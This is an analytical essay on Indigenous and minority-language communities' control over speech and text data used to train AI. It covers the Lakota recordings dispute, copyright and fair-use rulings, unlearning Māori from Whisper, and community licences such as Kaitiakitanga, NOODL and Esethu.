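Under Te Mana Raraunga's 2018 principles, a recording of someone without Māori ancestry speaking te reo would seem to count as Māori data, yet the speaker has no part in governing it. People of Māori descent who can't converse in the language, a far larger group, do have a part. This is consistent if the language is an inheritance. But they also have the most to gain from a good teaching app, and may be more willing to share an elder's recordings than the elder was. Te Mana Raraunga accepts that individual and group rights need balancing and says that collective rights will prevail "in some contexts", but doesn't specify which.

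Tribes that share a language can also disagree. The Lakota Language Reclamation Project lists separate language resolutions, research codes and cultural codes from Standing Rock, Rosebud, Cheyenne River and Sisseton Wahpeton, and Rosebud has its own preferred spelling system. *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language* (Myles, 2021) portrays such disagreement through a picture and story. In the story, the trickster Uŋktómi disguises himself as a white man and teaches each reservation a different way to write. The adults then fight over spelling while fewer and fewer children speak the language.

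A speech recogniser has to use a particular spelling, so a developer takes a side in this dispute over spelling when it chooses a data supplier. Taken Alive says that Apple's Lakota settings on the iPhone use the spelling from the consortium's dictionary, and asks who gave Apple the data.

### Language communities and data communities

Unlike Standing Rock, the Luo in Kenya have no tribal government for developers to ask. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) records a panel on this problem at the Internet Governance Forum. Melissa Omino, who directs an intellectual property centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, distinguished the language community, which has preserved the language, from the data community, the African developers who turn it into datasets. Developers and funders deal mostly with the data community because it has the skills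 and the files and is easy to contact. Its members may well speak the language, but that does not authorise them to decide for its other speakers.

Omino wants a company to consult the community before making agreements with individuals, to check back later instead of relying on one permission, and to accept a veto over harmful uses. Omino also thinks communities should say for themselves what they want in return. In Omino's conversations with them, including some through Maseno University in western Kenya, they asked for something lasting that everybody could use, which a royalty would not provide.

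Deshni Govender, a South African lawyer on the same panel, warned that extraction also happens within countries, under the name of open collaboration. Like a company in California, a university in Nairobi can treat a Kenyan village as a source of data.

Omino's order of events is harder to apply to volunteers, who can contribute recordings without consulting anyone. Mozilla's Common Voice has gathered more than 30,000 hours in over 180 languages from people who read sentences into a phone or computer, and it publishes the recordings under the open licence CC0. Mark Irura of Mozilla, who chaired the panel, said that sentiment among language communities about this arrangement had changed.

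Pay makes individual deals more attractive, as with the speakers Meta paid through local organisations. Paying speakers treats them better than using their unpaid uploads, but it still assumes that the recording is the speaker's own to sell. It is hard to see who that would wrong in a language like Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. But if a language has forty elderly speakers, they may have sold most of what a developer needs before their relatives hear about it.

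### The dispute over the Lakota recordings

The Lakota Language Consortium is the non-profit that recorded Delores Taken Alive and whose dictionary spelling Apple uses. Two Europeans, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the organization, which sells textbooks, dictionaries and classes. Schafer (2024), reporting for the Native news outlet ICT, writes that Ullrich began working with Taken Alive in 2005 and that the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe at first saw the work as a way to revive the language.

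Speakers signed a release and were paid up to $50 an hour. A 2007 release gives the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" the recordings in all current and future formats, and extends this permission to any company it authorizes. Annual income per person in Ray Taken Alive's county was $16,449, so a hundred hours of recording at the top rate would have brought in nearly a third of that amount.

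After Taken Alive's grandmother died in 2020, he asked for her recordings. He says Ullrich told him he could not share them without a grant. In January 2021 Taken Alive put a lesson based on the consortium's grammar book on the learning app Memrise, which deleted it after a copyright notice. He then added up figures from the consortium's tax filings and found that it had taken in about $1.35 million over five years from classes, books and services. That total is revenue before costs, including the consortium's own teaching and editing, so it doesn't show what the recordings earned.

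The Tribe banned the consortium from its lands in May 2022. The following year the consortium's leaders filed an ethics complaint against Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, putting their teaching licences at risk. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, and the state board ruled in the couple's favour. The Oglala Sioux Tribe did not write. It had backed the consortium in the past, and three schools on its reservation work with the consortium. According to Schafer, most of the consortium's board is Native.

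The Tribe has since sued in its own court. Its Cultural Resource Code of 2015 restricts the sale of cultural resources on the reservation, and under its definition these "may include" intangible resources that represent the language. The Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) replies that the speakers knowingly licensed their own words for money. It argues that, on the Tribe's reading of the code, a member would need the council's permission to sell a written story or dub a film into Lakota. The motion asks the court to apply the code only to works the Tribe already owns. It also says that the Consortium sent the Tribe the recordings at issue in October 2022, with a free and permanent licence to use them.

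The filing gives one side's case, but the concern it raises about members' freedom is reasonable. Its remedy goes too far, because the Tribe would have no say over any recording that it had not made, bought or received as a gift. A licence to use the recordings would not normally let the Tribe stop the consortium from licensing them to somebody else. A narrower rule could leave elders free to tell and sell their stories but stop them from signing over unlimited rights to an outsider.

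The dispute is about schoolbooks, but the release looks broad enough to let an AI company train on the recordings with the consortium's permission. Nobody who signed it in 2007 could have had that in mind, so even the individual consent was hardly informed. *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article on the case, adds that the consortium has used millions of dollars in federal grants that could have gone to Indigenous-led organisations, and now has great influence over Lakota well beyond Standing Rock.

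Transferring archives can cause less trouble. *Nakota communities reclaim audio recordings housed at Indiana University* (BigEagle, 2026) reports that speakers of a closely related language are getting their recordings back.

### Ownership, gatekeepers and decline

Critics object that nobody owns a language, which is true in copyright law. Many in the movement would agree, since they speak of guardianship rather than ownership. Taken Alive objected to a company's claim of ownership, but he also wants outsiders to get permission to use the language. That demand is much harder to defend than control over recordings, because a linguist who learns Lakota and writes a poem in it has taken nothing from anyone's archive. Developers mostly want recordings, transcripts and stories, so the movement can drop the demand without losing much bargaining power.

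The objection about gatekeepers is more serious. A council may speak mainly for its officials or its loudest families, and if it controls access to data, it can use that control to reward friends. Defenders can reply that an elected council is accountable to voters, while a company that picks its own partners will tend to pick agreeable ones. That reply works for Standing Rock, but less well for an unelected broadcaster or language board, and hardly at all for the 5 million Luo. Unelected bodies have a better claim to manage a particular archive on terms its contributors accepted than to refuse access to data on behalf of every speaker.

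Refusal may also hasten a language's decline. Native News Online published a call from the Oceti Sakowin Treaty Councils for emergency operations to save Lakota, which they say is close to irretrievable loss. If they are right, a tool that transcribed old tapes for teachers would be worth having soon. The council and Pine reply that companies exaggerate what AI can do for Indigenous languages and draw money away from the community work that keeps people speaking them. They also point to harm from bad output, such as the unintelligible disaster information that US emergency services sent to Alaska Native communities.

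Neither side has much evidence about how sharing data affects the number of speakers. Standing Rock wants Lakota and Dakota to be its citizens' first language by 2045, which depends mainly on what language adults speak to small children. Keeping recordings from a company doesn't have to stop a tribe from using them in its own classrooms. A community that withholds a recording can still release it later, but can't recall it once developers have copied it. Waiting to share is therefore often reasonable, as long as someone records the elders in the meantime.

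## What the law lets a community refuse

A tribe that keeps its own tapes can refuse to share them without going to court. It needs the law when a broadcaster or university owns the tapes, or when a developer has already copied them from the web. Most of these disputes fall under copyright, which legislators designed for individual authors and their publishers.

### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright covers particular works, such as a book, a broadcast or a recorded story. Nobody can own a Māori word or a rule of Lakota grammar, so a developer that learns them from recordings it may lawfully use owes the speakers nothing. Spano and Zhang (2025), in *Indigenous data sovereignty in intangible cultural heritage governance*, point to two requirements that exclude most oral tradition. The work must exist in some fixed form, and its author must be a specific person or organisation, which rules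 out a story that a people has told for three hundred years.

Recording an oral story fixes it in a form that copyright can protect, but the rights may go to the person who recorded it. The legal scholar Pınar Oruç, whom Spano and Zhang cite, argues that outsiders who document an oral tradition hold authorship of that version of it. The rights to a missionary's collection of legends or a linguist's field tapes can therefore belong to someone outside the community. New Zealand law gives speakers slightly more protection. Original spoken words are under copyright there once anyone records them, so an elder who makes up a story can own the words while the radio station that taped it owns the recording. An elder who repeats a traditional story has a much weaker claim.

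Copyright also expires. In New Zealand, copyright in a sound recording has generally lasted 50 years after it was made or first released, although the government has promised the European Union that it will add 20 years. A station that recorded and broadcast an interview in 1970 lost its rights in the tape at the end of 2020. Recordings of the oldest speakers, who are the hardest to replace, lose protection first. A company that trains a speech recogniser on tapes whose copyright has expired gets a new copyright in its software.

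### Fair use in the United States

A court generally applies the copyright law of the country where the copying happened, and many of the largest developers train in the United States. International treaties let a New Zealand broadcaster sue there. It would then have to overcome the American doctrine of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

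Two federal judges applied this test to AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but did not excuse the company's permanent library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had offered little evidence of harm to the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both rulings depend on the evidence in their own cases. In May, the US Copyright Office had said that some training may be fair use and some may not.

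The first appeals court to consider the question ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence built a search engine for legal questions to compete with Westlaw, a research service that Thomson Reuters owns. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, and many of the questions in them were copied from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), decided in September, the court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright. It also held that the copying was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

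Ross's tool returned passages from existing judicial opinions and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

A community with its own language tools is in some ways better placed to use this ruling than a novelist. Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function on its headnotes, much as Te Hiku trained its recogniser on its transcripts. A company that copied those transcripts to sell a rival Māori recogniser would look much like Ross. The comparison is weaker on originality, because a headnote involves an editor's choices and a faithful transcript adds little to what the speaker said, so Te Hiku would probably need rights in the speech itself. A community that owns an archive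 but has never built or licensed anything from it would find it harder to show that the copying harmed a market. Building a tool may therefore strengthen a community's legal position as well as its outside option.

In a much larger case that is still undecided, Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies argue that their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November. OpenAI has quoted 20 supportive briefs, including one from the US government, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The written arguments were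 complete by 24 November, but the court had yet to schedule a hearing, according to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs.

Several of the briefs that Rijo describes dispute market dilution, the theory that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing text even if it never copies their sentences. The theory fits small languages unusually well. Machine-written pages had already crowded out human writing on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and machine-written books could quickly do the same in a bookshop with only forty titles in a language. A large financial loss would be harder to prove, since so few people buy the books.

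Even a community that won in court might receive very little. US law offers statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, but generally only to owners who registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, roughly $3,000 a book, covered only registered titles. A radio station in New Zealand's far north has had no reason to register its interviews there. It would instead have to prove its actual losses or the developer's profits from the copying, and for a small language both are likely to be less than the lawyers' fees.

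### Europe, Australia and New Zealand

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive includes exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for mining unless the rights holder has reserved that right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable, such as an instruction to crawlers in a website's settings. A Sámi publisher in Sweden or Finland can therefore refuse in advance at almost no cost. The refusal covers only works it holds the rights to and does nothing about copies on other people's sites.

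Article 3 has no such opt-out, so research organisations and cultural heritage institutions can mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. In 2024 a Hamburg court let the non-profit LAION rely on the research exception for a public image dataset, even though companies also train on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, even if they train them elsewhere. They must have a policy for respecting reservations and publish a summary of their training material. Under the official template, large developers list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. That list would answer part of what Te Hiku asked OpenAI, although a small station's website could easily fall below the cutoff. A new version of Whisper might be exempt from both duties, because under the European Commission's guidelines a model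 that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

Australia has no general fair use doctrine, and in October 2025 its government ruled out a text and data mining exception for AI. New Zealand also lacks a general exception for text and data mining. Its law permits "fair dealing" for purposes such as research, private study and news reporting, but training a commercial model would be hard to fit under any of them. On paper, a rights holder in either country has stronger grounds to refuse than one in the United States.

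In practice, a developer can avoid a country's law on training by training its model elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in London, it dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the judge rejected a further claim that the finished model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Courts in Australia and New Zealand are free to disagree, but they often consult British decisions. A strict national law on training therefore protects a community mainly against local developers, who may be the ones it most wants to work with.

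### Treaties, declarations and official guidance

Other areas of law recognise the rights of peoples as well as authors. They better describe what communities want to protect, but most don't give a community anyone it can sue.

| Source | What it offers | Could a court enforce it against a foreign developer? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Article 31 (2007) | A right to control cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and the intellectual property in them | Not directly, because it is a non-binding declaration addressed to states |
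| Treaty of Waitangi (1840) | Protection by the New Zealand government of te reo Māori as a *taonga* | No, because it binds the government |
| Waitangi Tribunal reports | Findings that the government has breached the Treaty | No, because the relevant reports only recommend |
| New Zealand guidance on Māori data and AI | Advice to get permission before training | No |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) treaty (2024) | Disclosure by patent applicants of the source of genetic resources and related knowledge | No, because it deals with patents |
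| Kenya's traditional knowledge act (2016) | A right for communities to consent to uses of their cultural expressions | Possibly, in Kenya |

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples lists oral traditions and literatures but not languages, which appear in Article 13. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration and later endorsed it. A judge can use the Declaration to help interpret an unclear statute, but it will not stop copying that a statute clearly permits.

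The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the government, has had more effect. In 1986 it found that te reo Māori was a *taonga* the government had a duty to protect, and Parliament made it an official language the next year. In 2011 the Tribunal recommended a commission with powers over the commercial use of Māori works and knowledge. Its later report on a trans-Pacific trade agreement defined Māori data to include language and called that data a *taonga* subject to Māori governance, according to *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (Taiuru, 2025).

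Taiuru's survey of public bodies found that 16 of the 24 with a data strategy recognised Māori and Treaty rights in some form, so Taiuru's complaint that the whole of government ignores the Tribunal's recommendations is overstated. But 28 of the surveyed bodies assigned no staff time to Māori data. Many tribes' own data is abroad too. Of 85 tribal groups with a web address ending in iwi.nz, 62 kept both their email and their websites, including membership databases, on overseas servers.

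*Māori Data and AI*, the government's guidance for businesses on data.govt.nz, uses the same definition of Māori data and advises against training AI on it "without explicit permissions". It mentions no penalty and describes itself as a high-level introduction that more detailed guidance will replace. A community could still quote it to a company that wants to sell to the government, or to one that says it didn't know anyone would object.

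In New Zealand, two Māori committees advise the officials who register trade marks and patents on whether an application conflicts with Māori values. Spano and Zhang describe this as the only clear protection of its kind in the world. Their advice could help stop a company from registering an offensive Māori brand name for its chatbot, but it doesn't affect whether the company may train the chatbot on Māori text.

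WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, admits that conventional systems don't protect old, oral knowledge. Its member states have been negotiating over the problem since 2000. The treaty they adopted in 2024 concerns patents on things like medicinal plants, but they have no comparable agreement on stories, songs and other cultural expressions.

Kenya's domestic law goes further. Its 2016 act covers stories, epics, poetry and riddles, and requires a community's prior informed consent before outsiders exploit them. A Luo group could try to use the act against a company that trained on recorded Dholuo tales, but would have little basis for using it against one that trained only on everyday conversation. Kenyan courts may be willing to hear such a case, since in 2024 the Court of Appeal let former content moderators pursue Meta in Kenya despite the company's objection that it was a foreign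 firm. Someone would first have to show that they could act for 5 million Luo, and a community that won would still have to collect from a company with most of its assets elsewhere.

### Removing a language after training

Deleting a recording does not change a model already trained on it. Each training step builds on earlier ones, so engineers can't simply remove what the model learned from Māori data. Instead of retraining the model from scratch, they can train it further to perform badly in Māori. Removal thorough enough to last may also damage the model's Hawaiian and English, while a gentler approach may hide its Māori without erasing it. Cross-lingual transfer makes lasting removal harder, because a model that handles related languages needs few examples to relearn a missing one.

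The request on Hugging Face to take Māori out of Whisper ran into nearly all of these difficulties. mmitchell posted it on the page of a small English-only version, which was not one of the models trained on the 1,381 hours, because that version had the most downloads and the request seemed most likely to get attention there. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could retrain the models, but suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts a label for the language of the audio before transcribing it. A user can set the probability of the Māori label to zero so that the model never chooses Māori as the language of a transcript.

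This hides the output but leaves the parameters unchanged. Each user would have to switch it on, and anyone who wanted Māori transcripts would leave it off. OpenAI could not fully undo the release, because people had been downloading Whisper since 2022 and building on their copies. OpenAI had also trained large-v3 on transcripts that large-v2 produced, so properly removing the data would require tracing it through more than one generation of models.

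Regulators can order more drastic remedies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, because the company had misled those users. It would be harder to argue that a developer misled people whose voices a crawler collected from a radio website, because they were never its customers. European data protection law gives living people the right, with exceptions, to have a company erase personal data such as a recording of their voice. That right does not extend to a tribal council acting for a language, or to someone like Ray Taken Alive who is trying to recover a dead grandmother's words.

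Removal is more practical at the dataset stage, before the next developer trains on the material. *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for communities that want their data taken down and a framework for the hosts who must decide. Two of the four researchers work at Common Crawl, whose copies of the web are used in many training corpora. If Common Crawl applied the framework, removals could affect many developers at once, though not the copies they already have.

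The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project in Canada had to make such a demand in 2023. It hosts 12 dictionaries, built with speakers and community linguists. After Indigenous organisations declined to take part in a computer science professor's research on machine translation, the professor's students asked the project for its data. The project told the students they needed the language group's permission, but they extracted a dictionary's entire set of trilingual example sentences anyway and trained on it. That October, with one of the dictionary's Indigenous editors in the audience, the team presented the results at a conference and claimed to have collaborated with the group.

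The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors wrote to demand that the team delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup, and stop claiming a collaboration. They based the demand on the OCAP principles, which influence Canadian universities but are not a statute. The project has kept the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't hear their side.

The team's unauthorised extraction harmed other people. A group of European linguists had asked properly for Algonquian data and negotiated a restrictive agreement. After the extraction, the Indigenous group turned them down, and the linguists left the languages out of their research. The project also halted some of its work on open access and on making its dictionaries easier to search. It posted notices forbidding all data mining. An earlier draft had forbidden mining "without permission", but the staff realised they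 had no time to answer requests.

The council and Pine advise communities to use anti-scraping measures or restrict public access to their language data. This is sensible advice because the law does little after a model is finished, but restricting access also makes a dictionary less useful to learners.

### Payment without a right to refuse

If refusal works this badly, a government could replace it with a guaranteed payment, as a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed in December 2025. Developers would get an automatic licence to train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, and owners could not withhold their works. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue once they commercialised the model, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A central non-profit made up of rights holders' organisations would collect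 and distribute the money. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that would allow text and data mining unless owners opted out.

This would spare a small community from having to find out who had used its texts, hire an American lawyer or prove what D was. A publisher whose books add almost nothing to a model's commercial value could still receive some money. But the money would go to copyright owners, such as a newspaper or a missionary press, and not to the people who supplied their stories. Songs and tales with no identifiable author would earn nothing, nor would tapes whose copyright had expired.

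The payments could also be tiny. India's plan doesn't commit to paying by volume, but if a fund divided $1 billion a year by each language's share of the tokens in HPLT 3.0, all Basque publishers together would get about $107,000. Basque has 3.2 billion of the dataset's roughly 30 trillion tokens. Paying by volume would reward whoever filled the web with machine-translated text. A fund could instead set aside a fixed minimum for each language, but legislators would have to write that into the scheme, and speakers of small languages have few votes.

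The law can also let the state collect payment on the people's behalf. Ghana's 2005 copyright act gives the President the rights in folklore, in trust for the people, and a national board can charge for its use. This covers traditional stories that ordinary copyright leaves out, but speakers of a minority language depend on a board in the capital to spend the money on them.

A community that mainly wants an income could easily be better off under a compulsory licence than it is now, when most developers pay nothing. People who want to keep certain recordings away from outsiders would be worse off, because putting a recording online for their relatives could be enough to license it to every developer in the country.

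## Licences that attach conditions to language data

A community can write its own terms and attach them to its data without waiting for better laws, as photographers and software developers have long done with standard licences. The best-known of these come from Creative Commons, a non-profit. With CC0, the creator gives up every right they can, while CC BY requires only credit. Extra clauses can require anyone who adapts the work to share the result on the same terms (share-alike, or SA), rule out commercial use (NC) or rule out adaptations (NoDerivs). None of these options requires payment or sets different terms for a start-up in Kisumu than for Google.

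A conditional licence is only as strong as the legal right behind it. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, quote a seventeenth-century English judge who held that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". If fair use already lets a developer train on a recording, the developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions. A contract can partly fill this gap, because people who accept its terms generally have to keep them even where copyright would have allowed more, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

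A community must also hold a right that it can license. According to Local Contexts' *TK Licenses*, the organisation began designing Traditional Knowledge licences in 2008, inspired by Creative Commons, but its partner communities were more worried about material whose copyright they didn't hold. Local Contexts now offers labels, digital tags that state a community's wishes. As Kukutai notes, such labels accompany the Passamaquoddy tribe's 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress, and they have no legal force.

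### Kaitiakitanga: guardians and barred uses

Te Hiku Media has a separate Kaitiakitanga licence for each of its main products. *Kaitiaki* means roughly "guardian", and the licences use the word where a commercial licence would use "owner". The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers Te Hiku's transcription tool, Kaituhi. Under this licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the tool, and whoever uploads a recording remains the guardian of that recording. The uploader decides which colleagues may use the recording, following the customs that go with the material.

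Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other companies' software send audio to Te Hiku's models. It extends guardianship from the data to the models trained on it and the tools built from them. Audio that a customer sends for processing stays under the customer's guardianship, though the customer can choose to let Te Hiku use it to improve the service. But people who share recordings through Te Hiku's app make Te Hiku Media the guardian of those recordings. The licences describe users' obligations to Te Hiku in more detail than Te Hiku's obligations, as guardian, to the speakers.

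Users must sign a binding agreement before they can access the service. According to Kukutai, they promise not to use the service for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori corpora, to mine Māori data, or for anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. The Kaituhi licence likewise prohibits any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool.

Without that last ban, a company could get round Te Hiku's control without ever having its archive. It could run thousands of hours of Māori audio from the web through Te Hiku's recogniser and train its own model on the transcripts. Te Hiku would be paid only for transcription, while the company would get the benefit of Te Hiku's most valuable asset.

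The ban also applies to organisations friendly to Te Hiku. A tribal archive that transcribes its own tapes with Kaituhi remains the guardian of those tapes, but it would seem to break the licence if it trained its own speech recogniser on the transcripts without Te Hiku's permission. Te Hiku might gladly give permission, but the clause still protects its position among Māori organisations as well as against Silicon Valley.

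Te Hiku grants access as it sees fit under its *tikanga* (customs and protocols), and it describes the licence as a living document that will change. This discretion makes loopholes hard to find, but a school that wants to build lessons around the service can't be sure what the terms will be in three years. The standard "inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles" is also hard for an outsider to apply, and only careful users will ask first.

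### NOODL: terms that depend on the user's country

Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University wanted a licence closer to Creative Commons, one that any dataset creator could use. With other researchers, they wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) and launched it in Dakar in September 2024. Meta, one of the companies that would have to pay under the licence, helped fund the work.

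*The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises the licence's clauses. It was published by CIPIT, the Strathmore centre that Omino directs. Section 1 defines a recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, but says the term may cover others. Section 2 gives recipients in developing countries a free, irrevocable right to use, change and share the data within developing countries. Section 3 sets the conditions. Everyone must credit the creators, and recipients who adapt the data must share the result under NOODL or a licence with similar terms. They must check where the new recipient is before sending it to a richer country. Users outside developing countries must pay a royalty or provide another benefit before they use the data.

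A "developing" country is any that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. The dataset's provider names the benefit, which could be money, computing time, training for local staff or a place for the dataset's creators on the project that uses it. This lets the provider ask for what it lacks. But a company can't tell from the licence alone what it will have to give in return for the data, and the provider must decide what to ask for, usually without knowing D, the data's marginal value to that company.

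The World Bank's income threshold produces some odd results. Tarkowski (2026) points out in *NOODL* that companies in China owe no benefits. Te Hiku Media would owe them because New Zealand is a high-income country. If the World Bank moved China up a class, Chinese users would become liable after a five-year grace period. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the analysis after Mozilla had supported the licence's development.

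Accounts of the licence also disagree about what African users may sell. Okorie and Omino say they may use the data commercially only outside Africa and other developing countries, so that people don't pay for a product they helped to make. CIPIT agrees. Tarkowski, examining the legal text, finds no general restriction on commercial use. On the first reading, a Kisumu start-up could sell a Dholuo dictation app in London but not in Kisumu, where its customers are. Until the drafters settle this, a start-up would be wise to get the provider's answer in writing.

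A community should also consider the word "irrevocable" carefully, because it means that anyone who keeps to the terms can go on using the data even if the speakers change their minds. This falls short of the continuing consent that the First Peoples' Cultural Council and Pine call for, but it makes the licence dependable enough for users to build on the data.

### Esethu: Africa and everyone else

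Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds language technology, thought NOODL should not treat the developing world as one group, because power differs greatly within it. Lelapa's Esethu licence favours Africa over everywhere else. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) prints the short licence text as an appendix. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under Creative Commons' BY-NC-SA licence. Commercial users must request a separate licence and, unless they are African entities, pay a fee.

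The team decided that a company counts as African if it meets either of two tests. It must be registered and have its headquarters in an African country, or it must operate outside Africa but have Africans as its largest shareholders. Many African start-ups register in the US state of Delaware to attract investors. If one of them has sold its largest stake to a Californian fund, it could fail both tests even if its entire staff works in Lagos. An American company's Kenyan subsidiary, registered and run in Nairobi, might pass the first test unless the licensor also considers the parent company.

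The two African licences therefore treat the same user quite differently:

| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| University in Nairobi, for research | Free | Free |
| Start-up registered and based in Nairobi | Free, but accounts differ on whether it can sell locally | Needs a commercial licence, no fee |
| University in Berlin, for research | Must provide a benefit first | Free |
| AI company based in China | Free, with the same doubt about sales | Pays a fee |
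| AI company based in California | Must provide a benefit first | Pays a fee |
| Te Hiku Media, for a paid product | Must provide a benefit first | Pays a fee |

Esethu is more specific than NOODL about where the money goes. Rajab and colleagues publish extracts from its commercial agreement, in which one party receives all the proceeds and may spend them only on producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, another African language. This spending pays speakers for new recordings. The published clauses give speakers no vote on which companies get a licence, and the original contributors get a share of later income only if someone hires them again.

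The first dataset under the licence has 10 hours of isiXhosa, a language with about 8 million native speakers in South Africa. Eight paid readers recorded it from a government magazine. Fine-tuning Meta's MMS model on the recordings cut its word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, measured on 40 minutes of speech by two speakers. A developer can get the 35.6% error rate without paying anyone, so the licence fee has to reflect the value of the 4.6-point improvement.

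Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume monthly fees that start at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and rise by 20% a quarter. On a plain reading, a year of fees would then come to 3% × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728), or about 16% of the original cost. If new hours cost the same as old ones, that would pay for about 1.6 more hours. The stated assumptions can't produce anything close to 893 hours, so a community shouldn't plan on that much growth.

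### RNZ's deal over its archive

The main alternative to a standard licence is a negotiated agreement about particular recordings. In September 2024 New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, announced one in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). Under the agreement, Te Hiku would train its speech tools on old RNZ programmes, which the audiovisual archive Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision looks after. RNZ has more than 60 content-sharing partnerships, but had never before opened its archive for developing AI tools.

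The parties agreed on four conditions. Nobody makes money from access to the recordings, and RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that it has already broadcast. The other two conditions are the limit on reuse and the review of the tools' accuracy mentioned earlier.

The English and Māori versions of the ban on making money differ slightly. The English rules out financial gain from access to the recordings, while the Māori rules out making money from the project. Te Hiku charges for some of its tools, so the difference could matter if it sells a speech recogniser trained partly on RNZ's tapes. A contract would need to state whether such a sale is allowed.

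No money changes hands, but RNZ plans to build Te Hiku's transcription service into its own work, and its chief technology officer, Mark Bullen, said transcripts would make the archive easier to search. The exchange is close to the swap in Nash's example, where each boy hands over what the other values more.

RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in principle in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori through an online meeting and conversations with individuals and tribes, and the announcement came nine months after the signing. The first batch came from a collection that was already open to the public. All three organisations are non-profits that wanted the project to succeed, so the deal is a good template for an archive and a community broadcaster. It is weaker evidence of what commercial developers would accept, since the ban on making money would put most of them off.

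### Gates, downloads and breaches

By April 2026, NOODL covered one dataset, according to Tarkowski. This was DhoNam, a collection of Dholuo speech led by Lilian Wanzare at Maseno University in western Kenya. The people who helped create it, a small fraction of Dholuo speakers, took part in workshops on how to share it and chose NOODL themselves.

A developer that dislikes the terms may be able to get Dholuo speech from another source. The earlier Kencorpus collection already includes some, and Polity's *African languages for AI* (2025) reports that the same Maseno centre is recording Dholuo for a much larger project. If that project releases its recordings on easier terms, D for DhoNam will fall, which will reduce the benefit that Maseno can ask for.

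The other two licences have spread a little beyond their first uses. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes how a New Zealand government lab made the Kaitiakitanga licence its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. The lab embeds the terms in each image, report or video so that they don't get lost. Others need Te Hiku's approval to use the licence. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* explains that its small team can't answer every request and puts Indigenous communities first.

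Lelapa AI's *Dataset Card for Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD)* lists 18 downloads in a month for the dataset, which uses the Esethu licence. This doesn't prove that the licence drives users away, because ten hours of recordings of people reading a magazine might not have attracted many more downloads under CC0.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Under NOODL, a user who breaks the terms automatically loses all rights and regains them by fixing the violation within 30 days. Licensors can act on a violation only if someone notices it. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its licensors may be unable to trace violators, let alone sue them. They suggest that governments set a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. Without one, a company that secretly trains on DhoNam runs little risk.

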